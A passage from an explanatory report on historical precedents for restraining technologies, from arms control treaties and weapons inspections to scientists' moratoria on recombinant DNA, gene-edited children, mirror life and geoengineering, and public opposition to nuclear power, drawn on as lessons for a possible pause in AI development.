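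HFCs never caused anything as alarming as the ozone hole, which is further evidence that a treaty can work without that kind of alarm. Both treaties covered the same chemicals, so the improvement also suggests that treaty design matters. The improvement probably came more from the schedules and the fund than from trade penalties, since the amendment's ban on trade with non-members doesn't start until 2033. However, better substitutes also reached the market in the 2010s, and the European Union and the United States passed their own limits. Nobody has tried the ozone treaty's methods on a product as valuable and hard to replace as oil.

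## Arms control among rival states

The ozone treaty threatened one of DuPont's products but no country's defences, whereas arms control treaties require governments to give up weapons they may need in a war. Profit is less of an obstacle to arms control, because arms makers sell mostly to the governments that would have to sign. These treaties are therefore little help in understanding how to overcome an industry's resistance, but they are the best evidence on how rival states limit something that each is afraid to be without. President Trump and his allies regard AI in this way.

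Rival states often have a good reason to agree to limit their arms. If two countries each scrap half their tanks, the balance between them hardly changes and both save money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion and ask why countries so rarely make such agreements.

### When inspection helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman argue that rival states struggle to agree on arms control partly because inspections can expose military weaknesses. A visit that confirms a base holds no banned missiles may also reveal how to attack it. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a country can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

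An arms control agreement needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that a rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Invented numbers can illustrate the first requirement. Suppose a country values getting caught cheating at 0 points, keeping the agreement at 30, and secretly acquiring the banned weapon at 100. Each year it can spend one point on a secret programme with a 10% chance of success. By Coe and Vaynman's formula, without discounting future gains, the country will keep the agreement only if its rival has at least a 22% chance each year of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded. If the weapon is worth 200 points, the rival needs a 59% chance.

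Spies and satellites might be good enough for the easier case, which would allow what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. The harder case needs an open deal, with inspectors. If inspectors who could meet the 59% requirement would also learn enough to make an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. But if inspection revealed nothing of military use, the model implies that the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon.

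Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They never limited armies or aircraft, because a country could quickly train conscripts and convert civilian factories to build bombers. Inspectors could have checked compliance, but Britain refused inspections, partly to hide how low its stocks of war material had run.

A proposed Cold War freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964 because it required inspections. Satellites later made the SALT I agreement of 1972 possible, and it limited missile silos and submarines because satellites could count them. The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, needed inspectors because the missiles were mobile. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised the United States could not accept them either. The final treaty allowed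 narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Iraq is a more disputed example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein had good reason to obstruct them, because the office that had hidden the weapons also protected him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams to help people plotting against him. They conclude that the war would have been avoided without this trade-off between transparency and his security. That is a strong claim, because the US government also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons.

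The three arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the races were important, but it doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, both sides must be open to a bargain before it matters how they would enforce it.

### The Baruch Plan

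In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. A committee advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had proposed that a UN agency own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. The committee did not think inspection alone would work. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

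Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, changed the plan before he took it to the UN in June. He left mining to private companies, demanded swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto that punishment. Williams (2005) quotes him opening his speech by telling the delegates they were there to choose "between the quick and the dead".

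Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the order of the steps in the American proposal as one of the main obstacles. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a resource survey at the start, while the United States would have handed over its bombs only at the end and could have kept making them in the meantime. If the Americans had backed out halfway, they would still have had their bombs and would have known much more about where to aim them. The Soviet counter-proposal had the opposite flaw, since it would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and left each country to punish its own violators.

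In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 warheads.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure to put atomic weapons under international control "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted the bomb to make up for their smaller army in Europe, and few worried about a race they expected to win. According to a joke popular in wartime Washington, the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. A government that overestimates its lead like this will also see less value in an agreement than it should.

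Zaidi and Dafoe apply Coe and Vaynman's theory to the Baruch Plan, and it fits. They find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have satisfied the Americans without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. But Stalin would probably have built the bomb anyway, so inspection may not have been the decisive problem. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would not have saved the plan, and that only very different circumstances, such as two sides of equal military strength, might have.

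Nuclear arms control is an imperfect precedent for pausing AI development. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas companies lead in AI and already earn money from it. A country that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but nobody can see a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

### Limits on testing and on new nuclear states

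Nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout, and by the late 1950s scientists were finding it in milk and in children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because instruments at the time couldn't always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow no more than three, and his government regarded further inspections as espionage.

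The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the clearest success for Coe and Vaynman's theory, because it banned the tests that other countries could detect from outside and exempted the ones they couldn't. The treaty also required only a limited sacrifice, since its three original signatories conducted more tests underground after it than they had in total before it.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, and a worldwide network of seismic and other stations already monitors for them. The treaty has never taken effect because the United States, China and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, North Korea was the only country that openly tested a bomb between 1999 and 2025. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials met quietly in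 2026 to discuss American allegations that China has resumed testing.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was designed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The five countries that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to pursue disarmament. Every other country that joined promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of its civilian nuclear plants in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

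In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were at most seven in 1975, and there are nine now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the gap between his numbers and the real ones doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. Many members never wanted a bomb. Others, such as South Korea and Taiwan, gave up their programmes under pressure from the United States, whose protection they needed. The treaty probably helped by giving each country some assurance about its neighbours.

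Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were practical because plants that make bomb material are large and few, and inspectors can visit a civilian plant without learning much about a country's army. But inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, and Iraq, a member of the treaty, came very close to building a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, later sought broader powers.

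### A biological weapons treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought such weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that further research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. It provided for no inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

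The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that was supposed to make vaccines and other medical products. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

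American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Soviet cheating went on for almost twenty years, compared with the roughly six years that the cheating with CFC-11 went unnoticed.

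The Biological Weapons Convention is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's theory, which sets aside countries that would not have armed anyway. By 1972 the United States was one of them. Otherwise the theory would have predicted no deal, because spies could not reliably detect a secret laboratory and inspections would have been intrusive. The treaty recorded a decision the United States had already made, while the Soviet Union ignored the treaty and gave up nothing.

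Later attempts to add inspections ran into the trade-off the theory describes. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that inspections would not catch cheaters but would endanger secrets about its biological defences and drug companies. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of trying to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. This dilemma is at least as severe for AI.

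### A chemical weapons treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, required members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watched. Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another country, but no member has ever done so.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile. Inspections were fairly safe for members because most of the plants belonged to ordinary companies, and countries could cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty. This is what Coe and Vaynman would expect of a deal that allows open inspection.

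The theory is mainly about detecting cheating, but in Syria the problem was how to respond to it. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but did not declare everything. In 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators found the government responsible. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018, and in 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

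### Giving up what nobody much wanted

Chemical weapons had little value for the great powers by the 1990s. Their troops had masks and protective suits, the wind could blow the gas back, and they had better ways to destroy a target. The weapons were useful to Syria's Bashar al-Assad, who was fighting rebels in towns full of people without masks, and he kept some.

Several other successes look less impressive because they show only that countries will accept limits on weapons they value little. The United States gave up biological weapons because it thought it didn't need them. The nuclear powers stopped testing in the atmosphere because they could still test underground.

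Some arms control treaties have required rival states to destroy valuable weapons. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped dozens of battleships, some still under construction. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, many of them nearly new. In both cases, each side could see what its rivals were doing and kept enough weapons to defend itself. No country has given up its whole nuclear arsenal while a nuclear rival kept one.

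Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, though it never had independent control over their launch. By 1996 it had sent them all to Russia in exchange for money and promises to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nobody knows whether Ukraine could have made the weapons usable or whether they would have deterred Russia, but any government considering giving up a strategic advantage is likely to remember the case.

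### How long the limits last

States can abandon an arms control treaty when the banned weapon becomes more valuable to them, as happened with landmines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Most members had no reason to expect an invasion and gave up little by accepting the ban. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty, with Poland's withdrawal taking effect in February 2026. Finland now plans to make a million mines, as Newdick (2026) reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the length of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this.

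These five countries left the mine ban openly instead of cheating, and most members have stayed. But all five border Russia or its ally Belarus, so the ban lost members where mines had become most useful.

Limits on nuclear weapons have weakened too. New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026, leaving their strategic arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Moscow offered to keep the main limits, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a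 reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

China has little reason to accept a freeze, which would leave it permanently behind the United States and Russia. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 for each of the other two. Equal limits would require those two to make enormous cuts. According to Trump, quoted by the Arms Control Association, China's position is that it would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing".

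The three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which is a small sign of movement. Bad relations don't rule out an agreement. War on the Rocks finds that countries have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, and the 1963 test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

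Four major limits that have ended lasted between 13 and 31 years:

| Treaty | In force | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan refused to keep a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States wanted to build missile defences |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, and the treaty did not bind China |
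| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired without a replacement |

An AI agreement that lasted as long as the naval treaty would give safety researchers much of the time they are asking for. But Japan gave two years' notice before leaving that treaty, and battleships took years to build, so Japan's rivals had time to respond. Many later treaties let a member leave on three to six months' notice. A country that left an AI pause with its chips and models intact could resume training almost at once.

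## Scientists' moratoria in biology and climate engineering

Governments have usually limited weapons only after someone built them. Scientists can act earlier, because they are often the first to see where their work could lead. Biologists have called for halts to some early genetic engineering, to the birth of genetically edited children and to the creation of mirror-image bacteria. Most climate scientists have avoided outdoor experiments in cooling the planet, partly because of opposition from outside their field.

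### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents. Another biologist telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer worked out a simple way to splice genes into bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and many more laboratories could soon do what Berg had planned.

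In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the likely danger. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

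| Level | Expected danger | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Lab coats, disinfection, no eating or drinking |
| Low | New organisms, but probably no more harmful than existing ones | Limited access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
| Moderate | A significant chance of causing disease or ecological damage | Gloves, safety cabinets, low air pressure to stop leaks |
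| High | Possibly severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treatment of all exhaust air and waste |

Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

The moratorium had lasted about seven months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules modelled on the Asilomar recommendations for the scientists it funded. It began to relax them within three years, as new evidence suggested that the dangers were smaller than Berg and others had feared.

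Commercial development was also quick. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, before the NIH rules came out. In 1978 the company announced that bacteria had made human insulin, and American regulators approved it for sale in 1982.

### Did the scientists protect the public or themselves?

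Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. Later critics, such as the historian Susan Wright, argued that the organisers had reduced a political question to the technical one of how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory, which biologists were the obvious people to solve. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Biologists then lobbied against several bills in Congress that would have regulated the research, none of which passed.

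Critics still want wider participation. An international summit in May 2025 called for a global process to write a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025).

Defenders of Asilomar reply that the scientists restricted their own work before anyone forced them to, and let journalists watch them argue about it. Their rules turned out to be stricter than necessary, and no recombinant organism from a laboratory is known to have caused an epidemic. Outsiders also had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and appointed a panel of residents without expertise in the field. After months of hearings, the panel let the work resume with a few extra precautions.

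The reply is convincing on safety but less so on self-rule, because a group can make a good decision while excluding the people it affects. Asilomar is also a poor precedent for a long halt, because the people who set the terms wanted to resume their experiments and chose terms that allowed them to.

### Genetically edited children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child and its descendants inherit the change. CRISPR, a much cheaper and more precise editing tool, made it a practical possibility in the 2010s. In March 2015 Berg, the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna and others urged scientists not to attempt it in patients yet. That December, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited children before researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement,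 but they did not call for a ban.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. The Science History Institute's *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) recounts that other scientists questioned what medical need could justify the editing, since doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Several American researchers had heard about He's plans beforehand but had not made them public.

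A Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. In *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), the Stanford law professor Henry Greely says that He has returned to gene editing research, without support from the Chinese government.

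The scientists' norm did not stop He Jiankui, but it may have helped discourage imitators, since there are no other publicly known cases of gene-edited children. His prison sentence probably helped too, and the two effects are hard to separate.

After He's announcement, several leading scientists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They wanted countries to agree not to approve any pregnancy with an edited embryo "unless certain conditions are met". BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that the NIH's director backed the proposal but that stem cell scientists disagreed about it.

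In May 2025 three organisations in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They cited unproven safety, the lack of ethical consensus and the small number of patients who would need it when other treatments are improving fast. In June 2026 ISCT, one of the three, listed a headline that gives some support to the safety argument: "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others."

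According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), the three groups calling for a moratorium on gene-edited babies represent biotechnology organisations as well as scientists and patients. Most companies in this field develop treatments that change only the patient's own cells, so the moratorium would do little harm to their business and might protect them from a scandal. The groups may still have good reasons, but their call doesn't show that an industry will give up a product it wants to sell.

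### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

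In *Opening remarks* at a National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) cited a letter in *Science* that warned as early as 1992 that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. Some researchers still worked towards creating mirror life. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a 2024 essay, explains that most scientists who had considered the question thought mirror organisms would barely interact with ordinary life and would therefore be harmless.

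In 2024 a working group examined the dangers in detail, and that December its members and others published a warning in *Science* with a long technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that it was safe. Some of them had tried to build mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they don't believe anyone is still pursuing it, and that several American funders have confirmed they will not pay for it.

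Governments have done less. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was still recommending an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. In March 2026, according to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board found that the ability to make mirror life was growing because laboratories had built several of the necessary parts.

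Mirror bacteria are fairly easy to renounce. No company is known to have a product that depends on them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites scientists who think the bacteria are more than ten years away and would take extensive investment. Their molecular parts are the difficult issue. Mirror-image proteins seem to last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which could make them useful as drugs. Researchers can give up mirror bacteria without giving up the drugs, but limits on the tools for making complex mirror molecules could affect both.

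### Experiments in cooling the planet

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by throwing sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight. Solar geoengineering would do the same on purpose. It could be cheap enough for one country to do alone. Scott Barrett recognised that this reverses the usual problem of getting countries to cooperate on cutting emissions, because they would instead have to cooperate to stop somebody from cooling the planet. Ending a programme suddenly could also do harm, because the warming it had masked would return within years.

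For decades most climate scientists avoided the subject of climate engineering, partly because they feared it would weaken the pressure to cut emissions. The Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen helped end that taboo in 2006 with an essay calling for research. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

Outdoor experiments remained much harder to carry out. In 2012 British researchers cancelled a trial of a balloon and hose that would have sprayed water, partly because of a patent application connected with the project. A climate scientist told Physics World that such research had to be "squeaky clean", with no hint of vested interests.

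The best-known attempt was SCoPEx, which Harvard researchers proposed in 2014. They wanted to release mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon and measure how it spread. SRM360's *SCoPEx* puts the amount at between 100 grams and two kilograms, far too little to affect the climate. In 2021 the researchers planned a flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test the equipment without releasing anything.

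The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, wrote that there were "no acceptable reasons" for the project in Sweden or elsewhere. Environmental groups also objected, and the flight did not take place. SRM360 says the Swedish government called it off, while Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* reports that the researchers suspended their own plans. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

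Two months later, the city council of Alameda, California, unanimously stopped a University of Washington experiment that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier. Poulin notes in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* that the council had learned of the experiment from the *New York Times*.

Small groups could stop these experiments because the researchers needed a launch site, local consent and a university willing to defend them. The opponents objected mainly to where the research might lead. David Keith, a leader of SCoPEx, told Frumkin and Peng (*Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*) that this was a legitimate concern but no reason to forbid research. He compared it to the complaint that airbags encourage careless driving. The opposition also partly sustained itself. AI Impacts points out that critics oppose experiments because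 nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but safety is harder to show without experiments.

### Why these fields could hold back

All four fields were small when restraint began. One telephone call was enough to delay Berg's experiment, and a single working group could include many of the people most likely to build a mirror cell. AI Impacts argues that a few prestigious scientists can have a lot of influence in a community this small.

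These scientists also depended on the same few institutions. A public agency or foundation could refuse a grant, and a journal could refuse a paper, as leading journals did when He Jiankui tried to publish his results. A researcher who could neither get grants nor publish would struggle to have a career.

Above all, restraint cost these researchers little money, because profits were still distant. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that another Asilomar would be much harder to hold. He argued that in the 1970s most scientists in the field had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, but that many now worked for companies that put commercial considerations first.

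### When private money arrived

The moratorium on recombinant DNA ended before Genentech existed, so the case is a poor test of Berg's argument. But Genentech shows how easily a business can avoid rules meant for public research. The NIH rules did not legally bind firms that took no federal money. Genentech also built its insulin genes from chemicals instead of copying them from human cells, which spared it the strictest precautions. Most companies said they would follow the rules voluntarily, which became easier to promise as the NIH relaxed them.

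Investors are now funding embryo editing. Fortune (2025) reports that the startup Preventive raised $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to The Independent, the company considered testing in the United Arab Emirates because editing embryos to create a baby is illegal in the United States and many other countries.

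In November 2025 the organisations behind the ten-year moratorium repeated their call in response to such companies. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejects the claim that "the technology is ready".

So far the funding has not led to a known pregnancy. Two other startups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, shut down within about a year of launching, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. One of Manhattan's founders, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics. When Stein visited for *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), the company was testing its methods on cells in New York.

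American law is probably a stronger obstacle than the scientists' norm. Federal law bars the Food and Drug Administration from even accepting an application to edit embryos for a pregnancy, though privately funded laboratory work is legal, according to a news report in Jewish World Review. The norm may also be weakening. In an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society in 2026, a journalist described starting to hear from scientists who want a more liberal approach but are afraid to say so publicly.

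Private money has changed solar geoengineering much more. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has raised $75 million. According to SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?*, that is more than any single government or philanthropist has committed to the field. The British government comes next with $64.2 million.

Stardust has broken several of the field's informal rules. It works for profit, wants to patent its reflective particles and made outside scientists sign confidentiality agreements. It didn't reveal what the particles were made of until May 2026. In a 2023 presentation to investors, it forecast revenue of about $1.5 billion a year once the system was fully deployed, possibly by 2035. The company has since said that the presentation no longer reflects its thinking (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*).

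Stardust says it will take part in deployment only under rules set by governments. In April 2026 it published its own safety principles. Shuchi Talati, who runs a nonprofit that works on geoengineering governance, told Hiar that Stardust "cannot create their own principles and then applaud themselves for following them". Keith, who favours research, also thinks companies should stay out. In *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*, he told Heatmap News that a firm with something to sell tends to overstate the benefits and understate the risks. Campaigners against geoengineering have less sympathy for this complaint. In *Solar geoengineering for profit*, Hulme asks why people who promoted the research are surprised that a business has followed.

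In 2022, a much smaller American company, Make Sunsets, began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without waiting for permission. The launches were paid for by investors and by customers who bought "cooling credits". Mexico's government announced that it would ban the practice, so the company moved its launches to the United States. Poulin reports that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons of the gas by 2025, which is too little to cool the planet but roughly 50 times the most that SCoPEx planned to release. Opposition had stopped researchers who submitted to an independent advisory committee, but it did not stop a startup that ignored most scientists' objections. The company may still stop for lack of money, as Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reports that it had 13 months of cash left in December 2026.

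Along with private money, public funding and global warming have weakened the norm. A British government agency, ARIA, is funding five outdoor experiments, and warming has made more scientists willing to consider drastic measures. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). But nobody has begun to cool the planet on a large scale, and Stardust intends to sell to governments, which can decline to buy.

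Frontier labs already sell AI to businesses and the public, so they don't need a government to buy it. Their researchers can still speak out together, as employees of AI companies did in a July 2026 letter. But the companies pay for the research, control the computers it runs on and decide what to publish.

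## Public opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops

The scientists who held back from recombinant DNA and climate engineering gave up little money. Large companies backed nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops, but public opposition still helped to halt their growth in several rich countries without any treaty. Some of this restraint probably did more harm than good, and several governments are now reversing it.

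### How American reactors became unaffordable

In the early 1960s, protesters stopped a reactor planned for Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Similar campaigns grew into national organisations, but AI Impacts finds they never defeated nuclear power directly in national politics. They had more success slowing it down. A utility needed one federal licence to build a reactor and another to run it, and opponents could contest both at public hearings. In 1971 a federal court also made regulators take each plant's environmental effects seriously. Protesters at Seabrook in New Hampshire and Diablo Canyon in California learned regulatory law and studied each plant's technical faults, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

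Delay was expensive because utilities borrowed the money to build. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion in equal yearly amounts at 10% interest. If the plant takes five years to build, the utility owes about $1.2 billion when it opens. If it takes 13 years, the utility owes about $1.9 billion. AEI's *Can America build nuclear again* reports that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months. Regulators also changed the safety rules during construction, so builders had to redo finished work.

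In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that nearby residents received less radiation on average than people normally absorb in two days. But regulators tightened their rules again and began to require evacuation plans for the area around each plant.

Local governments had something close to a veto over new nuclear plants because they could refuse to take part in evacuation planning. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that residents could not safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant, and it refused to take part in any plan. The utility finished the plant for about $6 billion, never ran it commercially and sold it to the state for one dollar.

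### Costs, demand and the accident

The cost of building reactors was rising long before the Three Mile Island accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that costs rose 15–20% in the year to March 1968, partly because labour and materials became more expensive, which also raised the cost of coal plants. According to the Cato Institute's *Would carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy*, costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors started between 1967 and 1978 and finished before the accident. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Hultman and Koomey's *Three Mile Island* (2013) notes that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

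Poberejsky and Gex reply that before the accident utilities had cancelled only three reactors already under construction, but between 1980 and 1984 they cancelled 32. Abandoning a half-built reactor wastes far more money than cancelling an order, so conditions had clearly worsened. High interest rates and weak demand may explain part of the change.

Construction costs did not have to rise everywhere. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* finds that they fell continuously in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs the plants. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that the study uses selectively chosen data and leaves out interest. Leaving out interest is a serious problem because much of the cost of delay is interest.

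The most direct evidence on opposition comes from comparing American states. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. High wages would not explain this difference, because they would have made both kinds more expensive. The study describes its evidence as suggestive, and it fits the rest of the record. Rising costs and weak demand had already slowed the industry, opponents added to the costs, and the accident helped turn the slowdown into a halt.

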